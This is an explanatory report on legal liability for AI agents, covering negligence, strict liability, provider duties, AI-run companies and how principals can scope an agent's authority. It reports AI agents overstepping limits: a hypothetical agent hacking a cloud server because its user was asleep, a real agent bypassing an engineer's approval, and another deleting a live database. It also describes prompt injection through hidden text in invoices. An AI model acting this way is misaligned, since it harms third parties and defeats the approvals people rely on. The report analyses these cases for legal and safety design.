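# Holding people answerable for the AI agents they authorise: liability, reckless authorisation and bonds

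## Authorising an AI agent: who is involved and what can go wrong

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. For example, an AI agent with access to a mailbox can send an email itself, whereas a chatbot only drafts the email for its user to send. Companies and individuals now let AI agents place orders, change files, answer customers and spend money for them. Sometimes an agent causes a loss that nobody intended. Nobody can sue software, so whoever switched the agent on, whoever built it, an insurer or the victim has to bear the loss. Lawyers and engineers disagree about which of them it should be, when the decision to let an agent act was reckless rather than merely unlucky, and how to make sure that somebody can pay.

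Definitions of an AI agent vary but overlap heavily. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI agents already in use, found that most definitions stress autonomy, the pursuit of goals and long, complex tasks. The European Union's description, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adopts for its work on reporting security incidents, centres on systems that act "without step-by-step instructions". *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the most useful account for questions of liability. IMDA convened more than twenty lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The group picked out autonomy, planning and the ability to act through tools because these features cause legal trouble. When a person does less between the instruction and the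 outcome, it is harder to say whose decision the outcome was, and software with more tools can do more damage.

### What a person does in authorising one

The principal is the person or organisation that authorises an AI agent to act for it. Lawyers have long used the word for someone who lets another person act on their behalf. Authorising an agent involves several decisions, even when it takes only a minute.

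The principal sets a goal, usually in ordinary language. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that it would be impractical to spell out every situation in advance, so the instructions always have gaps. For example, "Get me a place in the Tuesday class" leaves open how far the AI agent may go to get one.

The principal also gives the AI agent access to systems and data. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes AI agents that work only in a sandbox, a closed environment where they cannot affect anything outside it, from those that can reach a company's own databases or outside services. It also matters whether the AI agent can only read records or can change them. Some AI agents operate a whole computer, clicking and typing in a browser as a person would, and can do nearly anything their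 user could do on that computer.

To assign liability, we need to distinguish an AI agent's authority, which is what the principal has allowed, from its access, which is what its passwords and connections make technically possible. IMDA, however, uses both "authority" and "capabilities" to mean the range of actions open to the agent. A principal who links a credit card and writes "ask me before buying anything" has given the agent access to the money but not the authority to spend it without asking. That limit works only if the model follows the instruction, whereas a spending cap that the bank enforces on the card works even if it doesn't.

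Finally the principal chooses how closely to supervise, and IMDA describes four settings:

- The AI agent proposes and a person directs and approves every step.
- The two work together, with approval at significant steps such as making a payment.
- The AI agent works alone and stops for approval only at critical points, for instance before deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.
- The AI agent runs without approvals, and a person may look at the record afterwards.

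The software hardly counts as an AI agent at the tightest setting, while at the loosest the principal learns of a mistake after it has happened. Looser settings hold most of the commercial appeal, and IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale.

### Developer, provider, principal and third party

The developer trains the model on which the AI agent runs. The provider builds the AI agent from a model and a set of tools and offers it to principals. A third party is someone who is affected by the AI agent's act but had no part in authorising it, such as a customer whose records leak. IMDA's group used a longer list, which treats suppliers of individual tools separately and splits principals into organisations and individual users. One company can fill several roles, as when a developer sells its own AI agent directly to consumers. The table summarises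 the group's notes on who controls what.

| Role | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training and testing of the model; safeguards inside it | How others adapt, instruct or use the model |
| Provider | Choice of tools; built-in instructions; features for approval and logging | How the principal uses the product; the quality of the principal's data |
| Principal | Goal, access, limits, supervision | Design flaws; breakdowns in outside tools |
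| Third party | Almost nothing beforehand; can complain or claim afterwards | Every decision further up the chain |

The AI agent is missing from the table because it cannot owe anybody damages. Only a legal person, meaning a human being or a body such as a company, can hold property, owe a duty or be a defendant, and IMDA's group agreed that AI agents are not legal persons. A client can sue a human agent who cheats them, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "An AI agent can owe nothing, so the duty must be relocated". In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost.

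Holding the software itself responsible is at least conceivable, since companies are artificial persons too. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) describes a hypothetical household AI that overhears its owner complaining about a coworker and posts vicious lies about the coworker on Twitter, using an account it had permission to use. The article does not rule out treating such a system as a responsible entity, but predicts that a human would have to buy the insurance. Proposals for AI legal personhood have not yet changed who pays for such harm.

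### Three ways it goes wrong

An AI agent can carry out a harmful instruction even when the principal means no harm. For example, a manager might tell it to email the full customer list to a marketing firm without checking whether customers agreed to that. IMDA's group saw little legal difficulty with harmful instructions, since a court can "look through" the AI agent to the person who gave the order. The practical worry is that AI agents refuse them less often than one might hope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that AI agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots. Part of the evidence dates from 2024, so it concerns models that companies have since replaced.

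An AI agent can also depart from its instructions. IMDA's group built its discussion around a hypothetical user, Alice, who tells her AI agent to check with her before any sensitive or high-impact step. She then asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Her details are in a document on a cloud company's servers, which are down for maintenance, so the AI agent hacks into the servers to get them. The break-in causes further downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. In its written reasoning, the AI agent classes the step as high-impact and notes that it would normally ask Alice, but that she is asleep and the class might fill up.

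Real cases resemble the example of hacking a cloud host to get a place in a class, even if that example sounds far-fetched. One member of the group described an AI agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval and put the change live. IMDA also cites a coding AI agent that deleted a company's live database despite safeguards (the PocketOS case) and another that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

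An outsider can also hijack the AI agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the AI agent will read as it works, and the model follows them as though they came from the principal. Another method is to offer a useful-looking tool that contains code for stealing data. The principal's instructions may have been sensible, and the person most to blame is a stranger who may never be found.

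Who pays for harm depends partly on whether someone misused the AI or the AI acted autonomously. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarises a legal statement on how English law applies to harm from AI, published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led body. The UKJT thinks developers and those who deploy AI are unlikely to be liable when bad actors misuse it, unless the AI was obviously dangerous. It thinks they are likely to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen that harm. The statement carries weight but does not bind the courts, and few such cases have reached them.

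It can be hard to tell whether an AI agent did what its principal wanted or departed from it. Vos (2026), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, mentions an Australian case from August 2026 in which an AI agent improperly moved its principal, a man named Andrew, up the queue for gym classes. Whether the agent was obeying Andrew depends on what he had asked for and what he would have minded. An investigator cannot rely on the agent's own account alone to settle this, because a model's written reasoning is not always a faithful record of what produced the act.

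### Negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused a loss of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The exact way the harm happens usually does not have to be foreseeable. IMDA's group gave the example of a company whose trading AI agent loses money by stealing from other users' accounts. The company could have expected some financial loss, even though it could not have expected the theft.

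People already disagree about how much a principal ought to foresee. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that, after so many published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions, anyone deploying one knows or ought to know about this kind of harm. Some of IMDA's group thought much the same. Others replied that "something unexpected may happen" is too vague a basis for liability, and that in Alice's case hacking was out of all proportion to running errands. The argument from published incidents seems persuasive for deleted files and leaked records, which are now familiar, but much weaker for a break-in at a cloud company.

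Gabison and Xian, who write about American law, identify two ways in which principals can themselves be negligent. Negligent selection is choosing an agent for a job without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision is failing to reasonably monitor or control it once it is at work.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. The claimant still has to connect the harm to the defendant and, for a product, usually has to show a defect, but taking care is no defence. In the standard English example, a landowner's reservoir burst in the 1860s and flooded a neighbour's mine.

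Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by another, such as an employer's liability for a wrong committed by an employee. Software that is not a legal person cannot commit a wrong, so the UKJT concludes that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system under English law, although an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses one. Gabison and Xian assume that an American principal exercises enough control over an AI agent to trigger vicarious liability, and much of their analysis depends on that assumption.

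Choosing between these rules means deciding what liability is for. IMDA's group named four aims. Accountability puts the burden on whoever was at fault or took on the obligation. Compensation restores victims, as far as money can, to where they were. Deterrence gives people a reason to be careful before anything happens. The group treated the fourth aim, room for innovation, as a counterweight, since firms may abandon useful products if they face unlimited claims. These aims can conflict. A rule that makes the richest company in the chain pay for every loss compensates victims well, but it weakens accountability because the company pays even when it did nothing wrong.

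### A shop with an AI agent

In an invented example, a shop owner has $20,000 of reachable assets, meaning money and property that a successful claimant could collect. She gives an AI agent access to the shop's email, supplier accounts and customer records for 30 days. There is a 1% chance that customer data will leak during that period, which would cost the customers $100,000 in total. Giving the agent narrower access and testing it beforehand would cost her $400 and reduce the chance of a leak to 0.3%.

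The owner is the principal and her customers are third parties. The company that sold her the AI agent is the provider, and the developer is a firm she has probably never dealt with. The leak could happen in any of the ways described above. She might tell the AI agent to send a supplier "everything we have" on recent orders, forgetting that the file includes customers' addresses and card details. The AI agent might attach the customer file to an email while sorting out a late delivery, although she had told it never to share customer data. Or a message disguised as a supplier's invoice might arrive in the shop's inbox with hidden text that makes the AI agent forward the records to a thief. The customers lose $100,000 in each case, but her share of the blame differs a good deal.

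## Who should bear the loss

If the law does nothing, the shop's customers bear the $100,000 loss. That outcome is hard to defend, because they had no say in whether the shop used an AI agent and could have done little to prevent the leak. The disagreement is over who should pay instead: the shop owner, the companies that built the AI agent, all of them in some proportion, or the AI agent itself out of money set aside for it.

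### The principal

The case for making the owner bear the loss starts with her choice to use an AI agent to save time or money when she could have answered her own email. If she keeps the savings while her customers bear the risk, they are subsidising her shop. She also knows which files hold card details and decides whether the AI agent can open them.

People usually think about responsibility for tools in the same way. If a car works as its maker specified and somebody crashes it, we blame the driver. We blame the maker only if something like the brakes was faulty. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, call this the instrumental theory of machine responsibility in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025).

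An AI agent is much less predictable than a car. Its owner can't tell in advance when it will ignore an instruction, and if she checked every step she might as well do the work herself. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, warns that users may be "saddled with liability simply for choosing to deploy an AI system". It adds that providers can make users approve actions after the fact, so that a harmful outcome looks like the user's own decision.

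I think this objection is weaker than it seems. The owner has little control over how the AI agent behaves once it is running, but she still controls whether it runs at all, on which jobs and for how long. According to an economic argument from 1980, that control is reason enough to make her pay for the loss.

### How carefully and how often

The argument comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), he separated a driver's decision about how carefully to drive from the decision about how many miles to drive. Careful drivers still sometimes hit pedestrians, so more miles mean more injured pedestrians even if everyone drives well.

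The first question is whether each rule would lead the shop's owner to take care, assuming for now that she could pay the full $100,000. If she takes no precautions, the expected loss is 1% of $100,000, or $1,000. If she spends $400 on narrower access and testing, the expected loss falls to $300, for a total cost of $700. The precaution is worth taking, and she would take it under either rule. Under strict liability she pays for every leak, so she expects to pay $700 in total with the precaution and $1,000 without it. Under negligence, if courts treat the $400 precaution as reasonable care, she can spend $400 and owe nothing, or skip it and face $1,000 in expected damages.

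In the general model in Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm. The total cost is x + p(x)h, and x* is the level of care that minimises it. A strictly liable person bears this whole cost and so chooses x*. A person under a negligence rule with the standard set at x* also chooses x*, because spending less exposes her to damages and spending more gains her nothing.

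The two rules can lead the owner to delegate different numbers of jobs. Suppose she could hand over three: answering customers' email, worth $2,000 to her; reordering stock, worth $900; and writing birthday offers, worth $500. Each job requires $400 of precautions and still carries a 0.3% chance of a $100,000 leak, an expected loss of $300, so its total expected cost is $700. Under negligence she pays only the $400, so she hands over all three jobs. She gains $100 from the birthday offers, while her customers bear the $300 expected loss. Under strict liability she bears the full $700 for each job, so she hands over only the first two.

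In Shavell's notation, z is the number of times someone engages in the activity and b(z) is the benefit she gets from it. The best outcome for everyone together maximises b(z) − z(x + p(x)h), so she should stop when the benefit of doing it once more has fallen to x* + p(x*)h. Under a negligence rule, she can carry on until that benefit has fallen to x*, so she does it too often. The difference, p(x*)h, is the expected harm that remains after reasonable care, and the larger it is, the more the excess matters.

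Courts could in theory treat delegating too much as negligent. Shavell suggests they avoid this because they would have to decide how much activity was right, which depends on what the activity is worth to the person doing it. Under strict liability they don't have to decide, because the principal herself weighs that value against the harm she would have to pay for. Strict liability also gives her a reason to take precautions that a court can't see. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror, and a principal's equivalent might be how attentively she reads the AI agent's logs.

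The argument seems stronger for AI agents than for cars. Driving another mile takes time and fuel, but giving an AI agent another task takes very little time or money, so without liability not much limits how many tasks people assign.

One obstacle to strict liability for delegating to AI agents is that courts usually impose it only on activities that are uncommon and that remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Delegating to AI agents is quickly becoming common. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues that courts should stop requiring the activity to be uncommon. On Shavell's earlier reasoning, this requirement is backwards, since there is more to gain from restraining a dangerous activity when millions of people do it. The danger requirement would still exclude a lot of delegation, such as letting an AI agent draft a newsletter.

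### Where the model fits badly

Shavell's 1980 article explicitly leaves out the cost of running the courts, people's dislike of risk and how wealth is distributed, among other things. Other assumptions in the article are more of a problem when its analysis is applied to AI agents.

The model works only if the injurer knows the odds. I assumed the shop owner faced a 1% chance of a leak, but a real shop owner has no such figure, and the AI agent she uses may change with the next update. If she thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size, strict liability will not stop her from delegating too much. A company that runs thousands of similar tasks a week can at least learn its own error rate.

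She also has to be able to pay. If creditors could reach only $20,000 of her assets, she would never pay most of a $100,000 judgment, so this report covers bonds and insurance in separate sections.

In the simplest version of the model, only the injurer can affect the risk. That is about right for customers whose records are stored on somebody else's computer, but less so for a website that lets AI agents place orders and could check them before shipping. Shavell proved that when both sides affect the risk, no liability rule based on the care each side took and the harm done can get both to behave optimally, because injurers and victims would each have to bear the whole loss to choose the right amount of activity. The choice of rule then depends on whose activity it matters more to restrain.

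I would worry most about the assumption about what the owner does if she doesn't use an AI agent. She may hire an assistant, and assistants leak data too. Suppose the shop must pay for every leak by an AI agent, but for an assistant's leak only when the assistant was careless. The owner then has a reason to prefer the assistant even if the AI agent leaks less often. Strict liability for AI agents alone could therefore increase total harm in jobs that AI agents do more safely than people.

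The argument for holding principals strictly liable is strongest for solvent companies that use AI agents a lot, put strangers at risk and have some idea how often things go wrong. It is much weaker for someone trying out an agent for a month.

### The provider and the developer

Another economic argument, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the harm. Gabison and Xian note that this argument favours placing the loss on the provider of an AI agent. Users are badly placed to spot a defect and may be unable to fix one they do spot.

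A provider can spread the cost of preventing leaks across many customers. Suppose it serves 10,000 shops and can spend $50,000 on a filter that halves the chance of its AI agent sending out customer files. For each shop, the filter costs $5 and prevents $500 of expected loss. No shop owner can buy such protection alone for close to $5.

The filter also changes what the owner ought to do. If narrower access still removes 70% of the remaining risk, it now reduces the expected loss by only $350, which is less than the $400 it costs her, so the provider should act alone. But if narrower access cost $100, both of them should act, and a rule that charged only the provider would give her no reason to narrow access. Shavell points out that the idea of a single cheapest avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone with a fixed amount of care. That assumption will often be false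 for AI agents, because the provider builds the filter and the principal decides what is in the folder.

Providers can reasonably object to bearing every loss, because they don't know what people will do with the product. The same AI agent might sort recipes for one customer and medical records for another. Gabison and Xian propose dividing the risk by contract. They rely on the Coase theorem, which says that parties who know their legal rights and can bargain easily will settle on a sensible division themselves. Lawmakers and courts would first have to make those rights clear.

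Allocating the loss by contract may work between a provider and a large company with lawyers. It does nothing for the shop's customers, who signed no contract with the provider, and little for the shop owner, who clicked "accept" on the provider's standard terms. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes how providers use such terms to cap their liability, require arbitration and rule out class actions, and users rarely have the bargaining power to object. Contracts therefore seem useful for dividing a loss among companies but unsuitable for deciding whether the victim receives anything.

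The other argument for charging providers is that they can spread the cost. In Shavell's 1980 article, taxi drivers who must pay for every pedestrian they injure raise their fares by the expected cost, and passengers take fewer rides. A provider that paid for leaks would likewise add about $500 per shop to its price, assuming it had installed the filter and the owners took no precautions. Principals would then pay for the risk without having to estimate it.

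This depends on how the provider charges. Taxi passengers pay by the ride, but if the shop owner pays a flat monthly subscription, her thousandth task costs her nothing extra, and she again has reason to delegate too much. She also pays the same as a more careful shop. Providers would need to charge by the task, or charge more for access to sensitive records, for their liability to influence her decisions as her own liability would.

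A further reason for charging the companies is that, according to *Agents Aren't Agents*, liability cannot discipline an AI model directly. The threat of a fine or a lost licence can deter a human agent, but only the people who build and run a model can improve it. The paper argues that LitAI, an imaginary literary agency whose AI agents pitch manuscripts to publishers, should answer for everything those agents do. It acknowledges that LitAI might respond to lawsuits by deleting its logs or splitting its business across countries, and that even with heavy spending on monitoring, its AI agent may go on defaming rival authors because nobody knows how to make these systems fully reliable.

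I don't find the second difficulty decisive, for the same reason as with the shop owner. A company that can't make its product safe can still sell less of it, or refuse to sell it for dangerous jobs. The first difficulty worries me more, because punishing companies for what their records show gives them a reason to keep poor records. Companies must therefore have a duty to keep logs, with a penalty for losing them.

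### Paying the victim first

If both the owner and the companies can reduce the risk, both should bear some of the loss. But the victim may then wait years for compensation while the defendants blame each other. One solution is to pay the victim straight away and let the defendants argue afterwards over how to divide the loss.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief published with the Ada Lovelace Institute, borrows from British law on self-driving cars, under which an insurer compensates the injured person and then recovers the money from whichever company was responsible. The person in the car is largely protected while the car drives itself. Interface proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents, based on who decides when and how an agent acts and how much of the outside world it can reach. As the level rises, liability moves from the user towards the companies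 upstream. Interface treats those companies as one group and would often hold them jointly responsible, so that a victim does not have to find out whether the fault lay in the model or in the software around it.

Interface raises the objection that this rewards carelessness. If less control always means less liability, the shop owner can protect herself by choosing the setting with the least supervision. Interface replies that neither side should be "fully off the hook", and that users would keep a duty to take care in choosing an AI agent, deciding to deploy it and overseeing it. That seems right, and it means that a court couldn't rely on the level of autonomy alone and would also have to ask who chose it.

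The comparison with cars is limited because a self-driving car needs official authorisation before it can go on British roads. Its passenger therefore has some reason to trust it, whereas a shop owner has only the provider's assurances about an AI agent. Interface also conceded that there was little evidence on whether the British scheme works, since no such cars were in use in Britain when it published the brief in April 2025.

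Once the victim has been paid, someone still has to decide how to divide the loss. Zhang and Xu offer one of the more detailed proposals in *Delegation Rights* (2026), which covers AI agents that work inside a person's account on somebody else's platform, such as a shopping site. They argue that platforms should have to admit agents that pass an independent safety check, and that the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk should be liable for it.

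| Party | Main responsibilities in Zhang and Xu's allocation |
|---|---|
| Provider | Acts outside the AI agent's authority; privacy breaches it causes; missing logs; misleading safety claims; ignoring a withdrawal of permission |
| Platform hosting the account | Shutting out approved AI agents arbitrarily; rejecting valid credentials; negligent login or interface security |
| Account holder (the principal) | Intentionally authorising a malicious AI agent; fraudulent instructions; unlawful use; knowingly overriding required warnings |
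| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt checks; conflicts of interest; failing to update standards after known risks |

Applied to the shop, this would make the provider pay if the AI agent emails out the customer file against the owner's instructions, because the agent has acted outside its authority. The provider probably also pays for a leak caused by hidden text in a fake invoice. But if the owner tells the agent to send a supplier "everything we have", the mistake is hers, and nothing in the account holder's row covers carelessness. Either the provider pays for her mistake, on the ground that its AI agent caused a privacy breach, or no row covers the loss.

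Zhang and Xu say that their economic model does not produce a unique liability rule, so the table is a suggestion, and I would amend it by adding ordinary carelessness to the account holder's row, at least for businesses. The model does support keeping a large share of the loss on the provider. When users can send any AI agent they like onto a platform, the provider bears only part of the harm its product causes and spends too little on safety.

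*Agents Aren't Agents* warns that holding everyone in the supply chain liable would punish some who had little practical control, such as a firm that sold training data years earlier. Paying the victim first would at least leave the dispute over who owes what to the companies, which can agree on their shares in advance.

### The responsibility gap

All of this assumes that somebody deserves to pay. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn as they operate create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what they can control and foresee. If neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do, it seems unfair to blame either, which leaves nobody to blame.

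Leibo and colleagues think AI agents widen the gap. They point out that it is technically possible to set up an AI agent that trades shares from bank accounts it controls, with no human confirming the trades. The agent's software might come from a loose group of volunteers, none of whom knows anything about finance.

One reply is that the gap concerns blame, which strict liability doesn't need. If a careful shop owner doesn't pay for something she couldn't foresee, her equally careful customers will, though making her pay may seem unfair. *Sharing Residual Liability* notes that the economic view of accident law has moral rivals, such as Jules Coleman's, and someone who thinks damages should follow wrongdoing will want a better reason to pick the owner than the incentives it gives her. I think the better reason is that she chose the risk for her own benefit and the customers didn't.

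Another reply is to require every AI agent to have a named human or company that answers for it. Leibo and colleagues find this attractive but insufficient. The owner may escape liability by arguing that she neither controlled nor foresaw what the AI agent did. Sometimes the owner cannot be found, because she has hidden behind shell companies or has died while the AI agent goes on earning enough to pay for its servers.

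The first reason counts against negligence rules rather than against holding named owners liable, since a strictly liable owner can't use that defence. The second is a real problem. Leibo and colleagues expect ownerless AI agents to become common but give no figures. Even an ownerless AI agent has to run on somebody's computers, so requiring hosting companies to identify their customers would probably reduce the problem a good deal.

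### The AI agent itself

For the cases that remain, Leibo and colleagues would make the AI agent answer directly, without claiming that it is conscious or has rights like ours. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused. Courts developed this rule because ships could do great damage while their owners were far away and hard to sue. A second precedent is the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to trade with, which capped the owner's losses. A modern version would require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance, and a court could take its money or shut down its software.

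In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) agree that the law must be able to connect each act of an AI agent to a human, but think that this will not be enough even when the human is easy to find and able to pay. Suppose a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can punish only Walmart. Walmart can screen and supervise its staff, and should sometimes pay when it does so badly. But only the employee knows what he is planning, and he can prevent the murders simply by not committing them. Similarly, people may train and instruct an AI agent with all reasonable care and still be unable to predict its decisions, and monitoring every decision would cost more than the agent saves. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law needs a way to put pressure on the AI agent too.

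Deterring AI agents by penalising them requires knowing which agent to penalise. In one thought experiment, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna takes the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. The problem is worse with AI agents, because one job may involve dozens of copies of several companies' models, and some copies exist for only a few minutes.

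Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company owned by named humans and run by AI systems. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. The AI system managing it would hold a secret digital key and could issue limited permissions to others, for example to spend up to $100. Any act signed with the company's credentials would count as the company's own. Because AI systems need money and computing power to achieve almost anything, the manager would have reason to avoid lawsuits and to be careful about whom it trusts with the key. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to deal with the public only through such companies.

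The older view, in the legal scholar Jack Balkin's words, is that law only has to decide how to divide rights and duties "among human beings". *Agents Aren't Agents* supports this view by arguing that making AI agents legal persons would not make them behave, because they have no reputation or freedom to lose and don't feel deterrence. Arbel and colleagues reply that deterrence doesn't require feelings, because a capable system will avoid a fine that would get in the way of its goal. They have built an online simulation in which language models change their choices as the legal penalties change.

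I accept that models can respond to a penalty put in front of them. That doesn't show that an AI agent would pass up a shortcut today because a court might rule against its company in two years. The argument also works only if the agent has something to lose. The agent in the shop runs for 30 days, and a fine after that can't frustrate any goal it has.

The larger problem is that an A-corp may hold too little money to compensate the people its AI agent harms. Arbel and colleagues would generally limit what its human owners can lose to what they put in. If the shop owner ran her AI agent through an A-corp holding $2,000, her customers might collect $2,000 instead of the $20,000 they could otherwise have reached. As safeguards, courts could pursue an owner who put in too little or ordered the wrongful act herself, and Arbel and colleagues are willing to drop limited liability if it works badly.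 The AI agent would be an easier defendant for the customers to sue, but the money still comes from a human, and how much they recover depends on how much someone had to put in.

Liability can still deter an owner who can't prevent a particular leak, because she can decide to delegate less. Shavell's distinction therefore weakens one of Arbel and colleagues' arguments for limited liability, that charging a human who couldn't practicably have prevented the harm "supplies no deterrence". Delegating less is a blunt response, since she may give up a thousand useful tasks to avoid one bad one. Pressure on the AI agent itself would be more precise if it worked.

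There is also a safety worry that having its own company would help a badly behaved AI system gather resources. Arbel and colleagues answer that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that a court can at least find and confiscate what a registered company owns. In a case like the shop's, though, the customers don't need the AI system to be a legal person, because everyone knows who the owner and the provider are.

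### Households and companies

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030. A man taps "Yes" when his phone offers to speed up his home internet. Three months later, two FBI agents come to his door because a swarm of AI agents has been connecting his house to the networks of nearby buildings, including a defence contractor's. A large company might have given its AI agents the same job with the same result. Should the law treat the man and the company alike?

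The contractor has suffered the same intrusion either way, which is a reason to treat the company and the man alike. A lighter rule for households would also give small businesses a reason to run their AI agents from personal accounts. But the man had only a button, while the company has staff who can test an AI agent and limit its access, can learn from experience how often things go wrong, and can buy insurance.

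The economic argument also leads to a different conclusion here, because strict liability makes people delegate the right amount only if they have a fair idea of the risk, and the man had none. Shavell discusses a similar problem with diners who underestimate the risk of food poisoning. If restaurants pay only when negligent, these diners eat out too much. If restaurants pay for every case, the price of a meal includes the risk, so the diners' beliefs no longer matter. He adds that this holds only for losses that money can make good. The victims in his example are the diners, whereas here the victim is a stranger, but the point about price still applies. A provider that is liable for what its AI agent does in people's homes will include the cost in what households pay.

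I would therefore make the provider liable first for harm caused by household use. The household would pay only if it deliberately misused the agent or overrode a clear warning, which is close to what Zhang and Xu propose for every account holder. A company that sets up its own AI agents should be liable first for the harm they cause, then recover from the provider if the product was defective. The victim should not have to wait for compensation while others work out whether the principal counts as a household or a company.

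The shop owner is a hard case because she runs a business but has no more technical help than a household. A limit based on the number of employees would be easy to apply but fairly arbitrary. It seems better to ask who decided what the AI agent could reach, and who could have known what was there. She connected it to the customer records and knew that they held card details, so she should be liable first if she carelessly tells it to send them to a supplier. The provider should be liable first if the agent leaks them by obeying hidden text in an invoice, because she could not have known that it would do so.

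## Granting authority: limits, records and approvals

If the shop owner's AI agent leaks customer data, how much she is at fault depends on what she allowed it to do and what she gave it access to. People will disagree about both afterwards. She may remember telling it never to share customer data, and the provider may reply that she connected it to the customer file. She can prevent much of this argument by setting limits beforehand, having software enforce the important ones, and recording who allowed what.

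Singapore has published some of the most detailed official advice on granting authority to AI agents. The government launched IMDA's framework for agentic AI in January 2026, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 20 May update that added industry feedback and case studies. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the digital ministry's launch statement, presents the framework as guidance rather than law, though courts may come to treat poor limits as evidence of fault.

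### Setting the limits

An instruction such as "help with the shop's email" could cover almost anything. It is better for the owner to name the jobs, such as answering questions about existing orders and reordering stock from three suppliers, and to list what the AI agent must never do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) calls this task scoping and distinguishes it from resource scoping, which means specifying which files, tools and accounts the AI agent can use or change.

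A plain-language list of forbidden acts is easy to write and can capture nuance, but South and colleagues think it is too unreliable to use alone. People disagree about what counts as "sensitive data", models misinterpret rules, and an attacker's hidden text can lead a model to ignore them. Ordinary software can enforce a rule about which resources an agent may use without interpreting anything. If the mail server gives the AI agent no way to open a folder, hidden text in an invoice cannot make the agent open it.

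IMDA similarly advises granting an AI agent only the access its task needs, and blocking a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. It adds that people generally shouldn't be able to give an AI agent permissions they don't hold themselves. Otherwise a shop assistant who can't open the payroll could ask the agent what everyone earns.

Few shop owners can write access rules in a formal permission language, so South and colleagues suggest that a language model draft them. For example, an owner writes that the AI agent may use the order files but nothing with payment details. The model turns this into a list of permitted and blocked files, which she corrects before it takes effect. Her check matters because South and colleagues leave open how accurately models do this. It is also a good use of her attention, because she does it once, before anything has gone wrong.

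South and colleagues propose that the shopping or booking site hold the owner's card and enforce a spending limit. The owner needs a limit on the total as well as on each purchase, since fifty small orders can cost more than one big one.

Total limits are harder to enforce when several copies of an AI agent work at once. Suppose $300 of the owner's budget remains. Two copies check the balance at the same moment, both see $300, and both order $300 of stock. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that prevents this by setting the money aside before issuing a single-use credential, so the second copy finds nothing left. The protocol checks AI agents against the same company record that governs what human staff may do. A related tool, the signed payment mandate, cryptographically ties a user's authorisation to the contents of a transaction.

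Some actions should have their own limits because nobody can undo them. IMDA's examples are permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. The shop's AI agent doesn't need to delete anything, so the owner can block deletion altogether. Email is harder to limit because the agent does need to send messages.

Finally, the authority needs an expiry date, so that the AI agent stops after, say, 30 days even if the owner has forgotten about it. She also needs a way to stop it sooner, and closing the app may not do that if copies are still running with saved passwords. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats ending the authority and stopping the software as separate events, and proposes logging the time of each to measure the gap. Its scheme sends a notice of revocation to the systems that rely on the AI agent's credential, but a system that misses the notice will keep accepting the credential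 until it expires. A one-hour credential limits that exposure to an hour at most, while a 30-day credential could leave nearly a month. Even after revocation, a supplier who hasn't heard about it may be able to hold the owner to an order.

### A record for the shop

All of this fits on one page, along with a note of what enforces each item.

| Item | What the owner writes | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
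| Principal | Her own name and the shop's registered name | Her signature |
| AI agent | Product, provider, version on the first day; a login of its own | The mail and supplier systems |
| Task | Answer questions about existing orders; reorder stock from three listed suppliers | Instructions only |
| Forbidden acts | Giving customer data to anyone except that customer; opening accounts; starting other AI agents | Instructions, backed by the access limits |
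| Access | Shop inbox; three supplier accounts; an order list showing first name, item and delivery status. No card details, no addresses, no file export | Account permissions |
| Spending | $300 an order, $2,000 in total | A prepaid card |
| Acts that need approval | Any attachment; any message to someone who is not a listed supplier or existing customer; refunds over $100 | The mail and shop software, which hold the act until she answers |
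| If she doesn't answer | The act does not go ahead | The same software |
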